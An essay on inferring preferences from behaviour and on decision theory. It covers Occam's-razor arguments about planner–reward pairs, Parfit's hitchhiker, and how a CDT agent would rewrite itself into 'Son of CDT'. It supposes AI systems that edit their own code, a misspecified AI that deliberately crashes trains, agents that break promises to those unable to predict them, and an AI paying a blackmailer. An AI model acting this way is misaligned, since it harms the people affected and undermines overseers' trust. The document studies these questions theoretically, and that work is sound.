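The first inequality holds because a program for π becomes a program for the greedy pair with a few added lines that score the acts and pick the highest. The second holds because a program for (p, R) can produce π by running p on R. Therefore, no pair that fits the behaviour can be more than c′ bits shorter than the greedy pair, and similar reasoning covers the other two. CDT and the wish for money were one case of this, with D as the planner and U as the reward function.

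How much this proves depends on the size of c′. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express the necessary steps, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, in short enough programs, but they don't say how short. One of the referees of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* asked for an upper limit on the constant, because the number of programs short enough to compete grows exponentially with it. If c′ were 50 bits, weights of 2⁻ⁿ could still favour the right pair by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The inequalities don't rule this out, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that the right pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

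### Reversing every preference

One awkward pair doesn't need such a reason. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would. Given −R, it reverses the sign back to R, so

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If p and R describe a woman who wants to be healthy but often gives in to cake, then −p and −R describe a woman who wants to be ill, is extremely bad at it, and succeeds only when there is cake. Both descriptions fit all her behaviour. Adding a couple of minus signs turns either one into the other, so neither can be much longer.

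If Occam's razor is applied precisely enough for two minus signs to count, it still favours the healthy woman, at least in a language that doesn't itself favour the reversed form. But two minus signs are a very small difference to rely on, given how differently one would treat the two women. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the smallest possible change to a description is disastrous. An AI controls two railway switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. If the AI's table of values is identical except that the crash has a value of 1, it will crash the trains.

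### Why the right pair may be longer

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable planner–reward pair for a human is well above the minimum length. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with people's judgements about what is rational. Nobody has written such a pair down, so their case is mostly informal.

The first argument is that a reasonable planner would have to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable planner must include this bias, along with how strong it is for each person and each product, and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine. The degenerate pairs need almost no detail about bias, because in the first two nobody ever makes a mistake, and in the third everybody makes the largest possible mistake at every step.

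A long description of someone's biases might still be derivable from their behaviour, in which case recording it would take few extra bits. Against this, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The people Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais choices disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. Someone who knew a person's whole policy would still have to choose among these judgements, and recording each choice takes more bits.

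The paper's last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one.

A referee complained that the submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* assumed this extra complexity without justifying it. The referee then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

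### Would the same argument undermine physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo was not convinced. He pointed out that physicists also break one thing into two. They look for laws L and initial conditions C that together produce E, the complete history of the universe, so that L(C) = E. This too has degenerate solutions. The "law" could ignore the initial conditions and just output E, or the initial conditions could contain all of E and the law could leave them unchanged. These solutions are at most slightly longer than the shortest program for E, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

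He then suggested that the right pair may be the shortest way to generate the policy, which would solve the problem. The degenerate pairs all contain π, and if the shortest program for π works by running the right planner on the right reward function, the degenerate pairs contain that planner and reward function too, plus some extra code. They would then be slightly longer than the right pair, so simplicity would favour the right pair. Everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved is consistent with this. Their evidence that human biases are complicated doesn't count against it either, because human behaviour is also complicated and only the difference in complexity between the two matters.

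Armstrong replied with an analogy to two files, each compressed as far as possible. One unpacks to a picture, and the other unpacks to the same picture plus a second, detailed one. If the pictures are even slightly independent, the second file has to be larger. The shared picture represents the policy, and the extra picture represents the account of which parts of the policy are mistakes. Kokotajlo answered that this argument assumes its conclusion, because on his hypothesis the pictures aren't independent.

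A theorem quoted in *In-context learning and Occam's razor* allows a more exact statement of what they disagree about. Ignoring a small logarithmic term, the complexity of two objects together is the complexity of one plus the complexity of the other given the first. Since anyone who has p and R can work out π, it follows that

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R given π).

The last term is the number of extra bits needed to pick out a pair once the policy is known. It is close to zero for the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is large for the right pair, while on Kokotajlo's hypothesis it is close to zero for that pair too. Nobody has measured it. Philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple method, which is some evidence that it is large, though not strong, since they weren't searching through programs in order of length.

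Armstrong also rejected the comparison with physics. Physicists are trying to predict events, and enough data would let them do that. The equivalent task here is to predict everything a person would do, which the observer can already do by assumption. Dividing the person into goals and mistakes is a further step. Kokotajlo replied that physicists need their division too, because nobody can tell from a list of everything that happened whether missiles would have flown if somebody had posted the launch codes online. This reply seems weaker than his first point, because the observer's knowledge of π already includes what the person would do in situations that never arise. A physicist with the equivalent knowledge could answer the question about the missiles without laws.

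Kokotajlo didn't believe his own hypothesis. He expects a better science of the brain to explain behaviour with many components, and he expects people to then argue over which of them an AI should respect as goals and which it should try to improve on. That seems the most likely outcome. The shortest program for a person's behaviour probably describes something like a brain and what it has learned, and it needn't keep the goals in a separate part.

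### Other languages, faster programs and more data

If the choice of language can reverse a comparison, perhaps a better language would favour the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could cheat by choosing a language in which the program "0" outputs that pair, and that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) describes attempts to settle on a reasonable language. Leonid Levin proposed a specific one, but it seems nobody ever used it. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* instead recommends any ordinary language without commands for particular objects, since description lengths in such languages differ by fairly small constants.

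Most people find it easy to say that a friend wants to be on time and is bad at planning. Armstrong's explanation is that humans have an innate theory of other minds, and that relative to this theory the division into goals and mistakes is simple. It is only hard to write in code, as walking and recognising faces are. If he is right, the usual standard, which excludes languages with special commands, would make the human brain an unreasonable language, because it has a built-in command for dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes.

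Kokotajlo thought a measure that counts running time as well as program length might suit a finite mind better. Length alone can favor absurd programs. For example, a very short program might simulate a whole universe with simple laws until some inhabitant happened to write out a person's policy, and then read it off.

Armstrong and Mindermann had considered measures that count running time as well as length. The greedy pair is slow because its planner runs π for every act it scores, so with four acts it runs π four times. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so running π four times instead of once adds only 2 bits, but a stricter measure adds the running time itself. The pair whose planner ignores rewards does well on both measures because it runs π just once. The other two pairs also do well if planners can read the reward function's source code, since they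 can then detect a disguised copy of π and run it directly.

Penalising only complicated rewards doesn't help, because the first degenerate pair has the simplest reward possible. Penalising only complicated planners doesn't help either, since the greedy planner is about as simple as planners get. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around this by using the planner that ignores rewards in some states of the world and the greedy planner in the rest. This would allow the complexity to be divided between planner and reward in any proportion. Armstrong later said that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three pairs, but that others almost as bad would replace them, and that excluding all of those would amount to specifying the right pair by hand.

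Some recent papers show that observers can recover rewards from behaviour if they assume a particular planner. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the person acts optimally apart from a known kind of randomness. Their behaviour then determines the reward up to a *potential*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s). Each time the agent moves from s to another state, add Φ(s) to its reward and subtract the new state's number, suitably discounted. Over a whole history, these changes cancel except for the starting state's number, which the agent can't change, so its behaviour stays the same. No amount of data removes this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that watching someone in sufficiently varied environments can guarantee a reward function that transfers to new ones, even if the observer never fully identifies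 the reward.

Other papers aim for less than the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a leader and a follower in a game. The follower's exact reward can be impossible to recover from a single observed pair of policies, so the paper looks for one that leads to approximately the same best responses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) allows for uncertainty about how the agent thinks the world works, and examines which acts remain possible in a new situation. These aims are sensible for predicting what an agent will do, but they don't help with choosing between a planner–reward pair and its reversal, which predict exactly the same behaviour.

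Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, wrote that a learning system could not infer people's biases and rewards together from the same data "without more assumptions." Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what a third person wants and where that person went wrong.

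### Goals that are short to state and hard to pursue

A goal can be short to describe and still take an enormous amount of calculation to maximise. Suppose an investor who has to make a thousand separate decisions about assets wants to maximise the square root of total income, which makes her cautious about risk. Her utility function fits on one line, but the value of each decision depends on all the others, and with two options for each there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) shows that for an investor who treats income from every asset alike, expected utility is feasible to maximise only if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each asset. The proof assumes the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that certain well-studied problems have no fast general solution. Camara's *Tractable Choice* explains that for many of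 the difficult goals, there are fast methods that guarantee at least half of the best possible result, but the choices of someone who uses them don't exactly maximise any utility function over incomes. In the standard theory of the consumer, however, limits on computation have no observable consequences. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved this in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, by showing that any finite record of purchases that fits some utility function also fits one that is easy to maximise. The indicator function is always easy to maximise for an agent that can already carry out its own policy, because finding the highest-scoring act only requires running that policy. So if the investor uses a shortcut, the plain description gives her a simple goal that she can't fully achieve, while the gerrymandered one gives her a goal that she achieves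 perfectly with hardly any effort.

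## Honour in the utility function or in the decision rule: the hitchhiker dispute

In the 2009 exchange, people argued about moving a fault from an agent's decision rule into its preferences. A year later, another LessWrong contributor, SilasBarta (2010), proposed moving some human virtues from preferences into the decision rule. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta argued that repaying a rescuer, and even looking after one's children, could result from a good decision rule serving selfish goals.

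His main example is a version of the puzzle known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A woman is lost in the desert and close to death when she is found by Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly. Omega will take her to safety only if it predicts that she will give it one cent from her bank account once she has recovered. The two never speak, so she makes no promise.

When she wakes up in hospital, paying can no longer cause anything she wants. A selfish follower of CDT would therefore keep the cent, but Omega would have foreseen this and left her in the desert. A selfish UDT agent pays, because it originally preferred living with one cent less to dying. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If she values her life at $1 million and Omega is right 60% of the time, being someone who pays raises her chance of rescue from 40% to 60%, which is worth $200,000 to her and costs only a cent.

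SilasBarta called such situations "Parfitian filters", because only certain kinds of mind get through them. He thought that natural selection was another one. Parents who neglected their children for their own comfort left few descendants, so people alive today come from long lines of parents who didn't. He set out two explanations for each of three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Explanation from values | Explanation from the decision rule |
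|---|---|---|
| A rescued hitchhiker pays Omega | 1a: She values Omega's gain as well as her own | 1b: She values only her own gain, but her decision rule is of a kind that survives the filter |
| Parents care for their children | 2a: They value their children's welfare as well as their own | 2b: They value only their own, but have a decision rule that survives natural selection |
| A prisoner won't inform on an accomplice | 3a: She would be hurt to see the accomplice suffer | 3b: She cares only about her own sentence, but has a decision rule that survived past filters |

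He preferred the right-hand column. He claimed that parents act just as a self-interested agent with a good decision rule would. He didn't mean this as a cynical view of parents, who feel love and act on it.

SilasBarta thought this also explained a finding about moral judgement. The philosopher Joshua Greene had reviewed experiments in which people defended a moral verdict by citing the act's consequences. When the experimenters removed those consequences from the story, people kept the verdict and said they just knew the act was wrong. Greene concluded that people rely too heavily on poor intuitions. SilasBarta replied that the best act sometimes causes no future benefit, so anyone defending it would have none to cite. That may be so, but people who simply disliked the act would also say they just knew it was wrong.

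### Which assumptions come free

SilasBarta defended the right-hand column by counting assumptions. Explanation 1a gives the survivor an extra basic value, concern for Omega. Explanation 1b also seems to add an assumption, the limit on her decision rule. But he argued in a footnote that this limit is not a further assumption, because it follows from one that everyone has to make anyway, that only some minds get through the filter.

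The principle is sound, but the filter implies only that the survivor pays. In the comments, SilasBarta himself said that it doesn't matter whether someone pays out of honour, gratitude, fear of hell or a fondness for giving money to beings like Omega. The filter therefore implies an unusual decision rule only if we already assume that she is selfish. If we instead assume that she follows CDT, we can infer from the filter, without any further assumption, that she has some value that makes paying worth a cent. Each explanation assumes either her values or her decision rule and infers the other from the filter, so counting assumptions doesn't favour either explanation.

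The commenters also disagreed about simplicity. SilasBarta's main critic, Perplexed, thought that a theory with both utilities and constraints had one more kind of element than it needed. Perplexed later offered to call Occam's razor neutral between the two explanations. SilasBarta refused, because he thought it was neutral only about the filter and still counted against the extra value. Nobody could measure how simple either explanation was, since neither side had written one out in full. SilasBarta had described only a class of decision rules, those that give weight to benefits an act is linked to but doesn't cause, and one commenter complained that this was close to a tautology.

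One commenter also anticipated Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, claiming that any model of an agent can be wrapped in a utility function with only a slight increase in length. An opponent compared this to praising a new file format for storing the same data in only slightly larger files. Both seem right, but the point doesn't help to choose between 1a and 1b, because the wrapper works for both caring and selfish hitchhikers.

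### A dislike of breaking promises

Perplexed's own explanation uses only ordinary decision theory. On this account, natural selection gave people a roughly rational decision rule and then adjusted what they want. It also made them bad at lying and fairly good at reading faces. A real hitchhiker promises to pay. The driver, who isn't omniscient, judges from her manner that she probably means it and takes her into town. She then pays because breaking the promise would bother her more than losing the money. Similarly, parents want their children to do well, and prisoners who stay silent hate the thought of being a rat.

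SilasBarta objected that his hitchhiker never makes a promise, so Perplexed would have to credit her with a basic desire to keep a promise that nobody received. Perplexed answered that the silent version was too unrealistic to matter. This seems fair if the aim is to explain human psychology, because natural selection can adapt people only to situations that they or their ancestors have faced. SilasBarta also pointed out that being bad at lying is the result of a filter. A good liar would have a little more money today, but people have treated the bad liar better because they can trust her. Perplexed could accept that too, since such a filter can let through people with consciences as well as people with honest faces.

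Another commenter doubted that filters select for paying, because an organism that fools the predictor also gets through and does better than one that pays. Evolution has produced many arms races between honest signals and fakes. The objection has some force in the driver's case but less in the parents' case, because a child survives only if it is actually fed.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a later *If Anyone Builds It* essay by researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, is closer to Perplexed's view of where human honour came from. It gives the standard explanation that keeping promises earns a good reputation, but adds that those benefits come much later. Natural selection has trouble finding genes that make people keep their word only when their reputation is at stake, so according to the essay, a general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. One of the commenters in 2010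 had similarly guessed that evolution could have improved the decision rule but instead made "a quick hack to the utility function". This gives a reason to start from an ordinary decision rule, which counting assumptions could not. It is still an argument about what would have been easy to evolve, and nobody in either discussion tested it.

### Flowers and bees

Perplexed thought that biologists already had a better account of parental care than one involving Omega. In 1964, William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping relatives as well as offspring. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping tends to spread when

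rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is one half, so giving up one offspring pays, in genetic terms, if a sibling gains more than two.

Perplexed illustrated kin selection with a field of red flowers that are all siblings. A bee lands on one and leaves pollen before it can find out whether there is any nectar. The flower has already benefited by then, and it would save a little energy by producing no nectar. But if one flower has a gene for withholding nectar, its siblings have it too. After finding several dry flowers, the bee tries the white ones in the next field. The whole hive soon moves there, and the following year there are no red flowers.

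As in the hitchhiker problem, the reward comes after the service, but nothing in the field makes predictions. Flowers also lack preferences and decision rules, which suggests that kin selection can't settle whether parental care belongs in the utility function or the decision rule. Kin selection explains why genes for caring spread, however those genes affect a parent's thinking. Perplexed more or less granted this, noting that parents in 2a don't consult Hamilton's rule when they decide, just as parents in 2b don't consult SilasBarta's theory. Another commenter compared it to taste, since the tongue detects sweetness rather than healthfulness, even though healthfulness is why the taste evolved.

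### When nobody made a prediction

The explanations start to differ when only one circumstance changes, as with the two programs whose goals were swapped for vaccine doses. Suppose the woman's reputation isn't at stake, and she learns that her driver picks up everyone, so nobody predicted what she would do.

| | Values the rescuer's gain | Dislikes breaking promises | Selfish and follows UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
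| Omega predicted her choice, and she made no promise | Pays | Would not pay, so Omega leaves her | Pays |
| Nobody predicted her choice, and she promised to pay | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
| Nobody predicted her choice, and she made no promise | Pays | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |

Perplexed had suggested part of this test, which was to compare what the hitchhiker pays with and without a promise, to find out how much she pays because of the promise and how much because she likes the driver.

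Human honour doesn't look much like the last column. MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?* reopened discussion of a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky asked whether a large enough benefit can justify breaking an ethical rule or whether the rule holds regardless. A commenter there observed that a UDT agent will break its word to people who aren't clever enough to foresee this. *If Anyone Builds It* compares an agent of this kind to a used-car salesman who is honest only in front of mechanics. People sometimes keep promises when nobody could have foreseen whether they would, and a few have chosen death over dishonour. This supports explaining human honour as a preference, or at least as an instinct that operates whether or not anyone can predict the behaviour.

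The same essay gives evidence that honour has limits. Not every culture extends it to strangers, and European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. This doesn't fit UDT well either, because the colonists were responding to weakness, not to a failure of foresight. The treaty-breaking fits Perplexed's view that breaking a promise has a finite disutility, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Raising Omega's price would test this view, because a selfish UDT agent would pay almost anything up to the value of her life, while someone with an ordinary conscience might refuse at a much lower price.

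A defender of 1b could give the hitchhiker a cruder rule, "always pay whoever rescued you". The hitchhiker would then pay in every row of the table, as she would if she valued her rescuer's gain, so the defender would need other evidence that a rule was the cause.

### When she can change herself

Suppose that after Omega rescues her, she can take a pill that removes whatever makes her pay. If she values Omega's gain, she will refuse, because the pill would leave Omega with less. A UDT agent will also refuse, because a perfect predictor would have foreseen the pill as well as the missing cent. But a selfish woman who follows CDT except for a crude rule about paying rescuers will take it, because the rule doesn't cover taking pills. Someone who dislikes breaking promises will refuse if she minds the broken promise itself, but may take the pill if she minds only the guilt.

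The pill therefore distinguishes values and rules that a person endorses from restrictions she is stuck with, but it can't distinguish 1a from the UDT version of 1b. SilasBarta's wording, that survivors are "limited to" certain decision theories, suggests a restriction. That seems wrong about most parents, who would surely refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children. The closest thing to evidence in the thread is a digression about whether parenthood makes people happy. One commenter argued that parents' happiness is real even though hormones help cause it. The same commenter would not have accepted artificial pleasure instead, citing a preference about how things actually are, not just how they feel.

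### When the child is adopted

For an unrelated adopted child, r is zero, so Hamilton's rule never favours the sacrifice. Selfish parents whose decision rule accurately tracked the link between raising one's own offspring and existing at all would have no reason to make sacrifices for this child. Parents who value the welfare of any child they raise would treat an adopted child like their own. Many adoptive parents do make large sacrifices, which supports 2a, though a crude rule covering any infant in the house would produce the same care. Kin selection can still explain where the preference came from, because in the past an infant in a parent's arms was usually a relative.

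The thread didn't discuss adoption, but one commenter raised the related case of parents who make sacrifices even though their own parents made none for them, and thought 2a explained it better. SilasBarta replied that a random change would explain the first caring parent in a species, and selection would explain the later ones. The first commenter eventually accepted 2b for parents, because some adults don't want children but care for the ones they have. This is weak evidence for 2b because, as Perplexed had pointed out, a birth changes the world and need not change anyone's utility function. Similarly, people can want any dog they own to be well fed without wanting a dog.

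### The prisoner and the coin

The prisoner's dilemma is a cleaner test. In the version in If Anyone Builds It, both prisoners serve two years if neither informs and three if both do. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Informing therefore takes one year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two to the accomplice's, whatever the accomplice does. A prisoner who minds each year of the accomplice's sentence more than half as much as a year of her own will stay silent. A selfish TDT agent also stays silent if the accomplice reasons as she does. If each learns instead that her accomplice decided by tossing a coin, the selfish prisoner informs, while the one who cares still stays silent.

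Programs that cooperate because of their decision rule already exist. In 2014, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute described FairBot, which reads another program's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is in different programming languages. Against a program that cooperates or defects at random, FairBot can't find a proof, so it defects, as the selfish prisoner does when her accomplice tosses a coin.

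## The preferences a flawed agent would give its successor

The hitchhiker's pill would have removed only one disposition, but a machine that can edit its own code could replace its entire decision rule. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors has a reason to do so. The LessWrong post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. In the 2009 exchange, Nesov suggested looking at what such an agent would turn itself into and treating the successor's preferences as the agent's own.

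### A rewrite at seven o'clock

Suppose a CDT agent that wants money can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. That afternoon it will play Newcomb's problem once with each of two predictors, who are each right 99% of the time. One predictor will read the agent's code at 8 a.m. The other read it at 6 a.m. and has already filled its closed box or left it empty.

What the agent writes at 7 a.m. will affect what the 8 a.m. predictor reads, and therefore what that predictor puts in its box. The box will probably contain the million if the successor one-boxes and probably won't if it two-boxes, so ordinary causal reasoning leads the agent to build a one-boxer.

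Nothing the agent writes at 7 a.m. can change what the 6 a.m. predictor did, so for this game the agent builds a two-boxer.

The agent does not turn itself into a TDT agent, even though TDT agents get rich in both games. It compares successors by what building each of them would cause, and by that measure a successor that one-boxes in the 6 a.m. game loses $1,000 and gains nothing.

The resulting agent is called Son of CDT. According to the Arbital entry *Son of CDT*, the moment when the CDT agent wrote the new code has "magical significance" for the new agent. Any agents it builds will also treat that moment as special, so a descendant written centuries later would still take both boxes from a predictor who relied on the 6 a.m. code.

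The date of a prediction is only a rough guide to what the successor will do. A predictor could copy the agent's code at 6 a.m., wait until noon and then work out from the copy what the agent wrote at 7. That prediction comes after the rewrite but isn't affected by it, so the successor two-boxes. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) adds that the successor would also keep using CDT wherever its choices match another machine's only because the two have a common ancestor.

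### Copies and blackmailers

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows how much can depend on when an agent is able to rewrite itself. In its example, a CDT agent will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent may rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy may rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4.

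At time 1, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because that will cause both copies to cooperate, which is worth 2 points instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it does nothing at time 3, because the other copy is by then a separate machine and defecting is worth one more point whatever that copy does. Both copies reason this way and get 1 point each.

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem shows what the successor's blind spot could cost. A researcher has a wealthy AI's original source code and a virus that would cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each. The AI can deactivate the virus only by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

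If the AI would use this chance to make itself refuse to pay, the researcher could predict that from the original code and would not blackmail it. But an AI that started with CDT doesn't make the change, because a rewrite now can't affect a forecast based on the old code. It expects the virus to arrive anyway, and then paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If it were certain of blackmail, it would even pay $49 million to stop somebody from installing the refusal. It would also have declined to protect itself before the researcher obtained the code, because someone could still find the original version.

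### Reading a preference off the successor

Nesov gave the date-dependent taste for $1,000 as his example of what Son of CDT might prefer. He described this successor as a sound agent that follows TDT but has a distorted preference, and he defined the original agent's preference as the successor's.

This differs from fitting a utility function to what the original agent does:

| When the predictor reads the code | CDT agent that never rewrites itself | Son of CDT | TDT agent that wants money |
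|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| After the rewrite | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Never (a coin toss fills the box) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

To behave like the CDT agent, a TDT agent must get the bonus of (2a − 1)M for holding two boxes whenever there is a predictor. To behave like Son of CDT, it must get the bonus only when the predictor relied on the old code. Suppose the CDT agent can never rewrite itself and two-boxes in the 8 a.m. game. This is a success according to the utility function fitted to its behaviour, but a mistake on Nesov's definition, because the agent would have built a one-boxer if it could.

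That is an advantage over the indicator function, under which the agent can't make mistakes. It is also why Nesov denied that he was treating CDT agents as TDT agents with crazy preferences. He said that the preference follows from the CDT agent's program without being part of it, just as the factorial of 72,734 follows from a program for computing factorials. The advantage is only partial, because in the 6 a.m. game the definition still counts leaving with $1,000 as getting what the agent wanted.

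Nesov soon doubted his account of the successor. He wondered whether the successor might be indifferent to the past rather than have strange preferences about it, because the CDT agent would already have lost the relevant part of its preference by the time it wrote the new code. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't understand what this meant.

Taken literally, Nesov's suggestion doesn't fit the 6 a.m. game. A successor that cared about nothing settled before 7 a.m. would have no reason to pick up the closed box. A CDT agent would want it to, since picking up the box causes the successor to have whatever is inside. Perhaps Nesov meant only that the successor wants the million but doesn't care whether being a two-boxer made the million less likely to be there. The bonus of (2a − 1)M has exactly that effect, so on this reading the indifference and the odd taste are the same thing.

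### The giant lookup table

Dai's rule in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory* is that an AI should do what its creator would have put in a giant lookup table. This leads to much the same successor. The creator codes its current decision theory, beliefs, utility function and memories into the AI, which then acts on the creator's behalf. One commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

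If the creator follows CDT, the table lists "one box" for predictors who will read the AI's code and "both boxes" for predictors who finished predicting before the coding began. Yudkowsky advised Nesov to picture the successor as this table and a "half timeless decision theory" as the compact program that generates it.

Another commenter tested the rule on counterfactual mugging. If the predictor made its forecast before the creator started work, a CDT creator reasons that no entry in the table can now cause the $10,000 to be paid, while the entry "give $100" might cost $100, so it writes "give nothing". Dai accepted this and said the AI would do whatever its creator's decision theory favoured.

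Dai also used the rule to defend CDT, at least for agents that can rewrite themselves. If nobody can tell a CDT agent's successor from a TDT agent before a prisoner's dilemma, other players will treat the two alike, and the successor does at least as well by defecting. Dai conceded that a world full of these successors would do worse than a world full of TDT agents. His defence also doesn't cover Retro Blackmail, where somebody has the agent's code from before the rewrite and a TDT agent would lose nothing.

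### Whether the definition assumes the answer

Son of CDT has a distorted preference only if one describes it as a TDT agent. One could equally describe it as a CDT agent that dislikes second boxes only when the predictor read the new code, or as an agent that just wants money and switches decision rules according to what the predictor read.

Soares and Fallenstein's description is closest to the last of these. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent has the same preferences at every time, but its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently changes between time 1 and time 3. On their account, the successor's fault is in this method rather than in its preferences. They call the combination of preferences and method an *optimization target*, and they say that a CDT agent's optimization target drifts.

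So Nesov's definition presupposes TDT, or some other theory in its place. He acknowledged this, and took an idealised TDT to be the theory that always gives the right answer for any preference it is given. The definition can still be useful if there is a separate reason to choose TDT as the standard.

One possible reason is that an agent with a good decision theory shouldn't want to replace it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves a result of this kind for UDT 1.1, a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. The proof assumes that an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. Then, for any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

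UDT 1.0, which chooses its response to each observation separately, can fail this test. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of doing so, and then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) and pressing red is worth 5q, so it presses red when q is above two thirds. It would do better to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The successor would want the same money and be better at getting it, so a flawed agent doesn't always pass on a distorted preference.

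But stability can't be the reason for choosing TDT over Son of CDT, because Son of CDT is stable too. Yudkowsky made this point about a proposal by the philosopher Gary Drescher. In the proposal, an agent chooses which facts to take into account when it imagines acting differently, uses that choice to reconsider the choice itself, and repeats this until nothing changes. Yudkowsky thought that an agent starting from CDT at 7 a.m. would settle on TDT for effects of its code after 7 a.m. and CDT for earlier ones. Whenever it considered extending TDT to the earlier cases, it would reason that it couldn't affect a predictor from before 7 a.m., so the change would have no benefit.

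The definition also depends on Demski and colleagues' assumption that only behaviour counts. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a predictor who rewards only agents that follow the silly rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. A CDT agent that expected to meet this predictor would turn itself into an alphabetical chooser. Recast as a TDT agent, that successor would appear to love options beginning with A, even though the original agent wanted only the reward.

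Suppose an agent uses the alphabetical rule to choose between "keep my code" and "rewrite it". It keeps its code, because K comes before R. The agent is then its own successor, so Nesov's definition gives the same result as fitting a utility function to its behaviour. We can use the definition to find an agent's mistakes only if its decision rule is good enough for the agent to notice them.

### A successor for a human being

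One can at least calculate a CDT machine's successor, because the machine has a program and a definite moment at which it can rewrite itself. When Dai suggested that an AI should do what its creator would have wanted, Yudkowsky objected that the creator "was running BRAINS, not a decision theory". Dai replied that one could approximate a person with decision theories, prior beliefs and utility functions, chosen so that the person would be unlikely to want to add an exception to the AI's rule later. This doesn't help define the person's preferences, because the approximation already includes utility functions.

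Nesov defines human preference as the preference of the AI that humanity would ideally write, regardless of what people would actually build. What counts as ideal depends on that AI's own standards, so the answer is a *fixed point*, something a procedure leaves unchanged, as squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. To find it, one would start with a candidate preference, work out which AI humanity would write if the process were ideal by that preference's standards, and look for a candidate for which the resulting AI has the same preference.

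Too many preferences seem to qualify. If an AI wants only paper clips, then by its standards the ideal process would presumably end with humanity writing an AI that wants only paper clips. Nesov tried to rule this out by requiring that the process not "wirehead" on itself, which roughly means that it mustn't succeed just by adopting a standard it already meets, but he had no formal statement of that requirement. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem for Drescher's proposal, since different starting theories may lead to different fixed points or cycle without reaching one. Demski and colleagues' theorems don't solve the problem, because they concern whether a given agent would choose to leave itself unchanged, not which agent a human would choose to become.

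People also seem unlikely to arrive at Son of CDT. Yudkowsky observed that humans aren't pure CDT agents, since they feel at least some pull towards one-boxing when the stakes are high. Most would think it silly to take one box if the predictor read the code just after the rewrite, but both if it read the code five seconds earlier. If that is right, we can learn little about humans from the clearest example of Nesov's definition, a preference with a date in it.

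### A distorted preference or a rule with a date in it

Nesov thought these two descriptions of the successor were roughly equivalent. Both imply the same choices in every game, and in both the flaw passes to every later descendant.

The difference would matter if someone later replaced the successor's goal, as with the two Python programs and the vaccine doses. The CDT agent has no reason to prefer either layout unless it expects such a replacement. An incidental choice about how to arrange the code could therefore determine whether its successor has a distorted preference.

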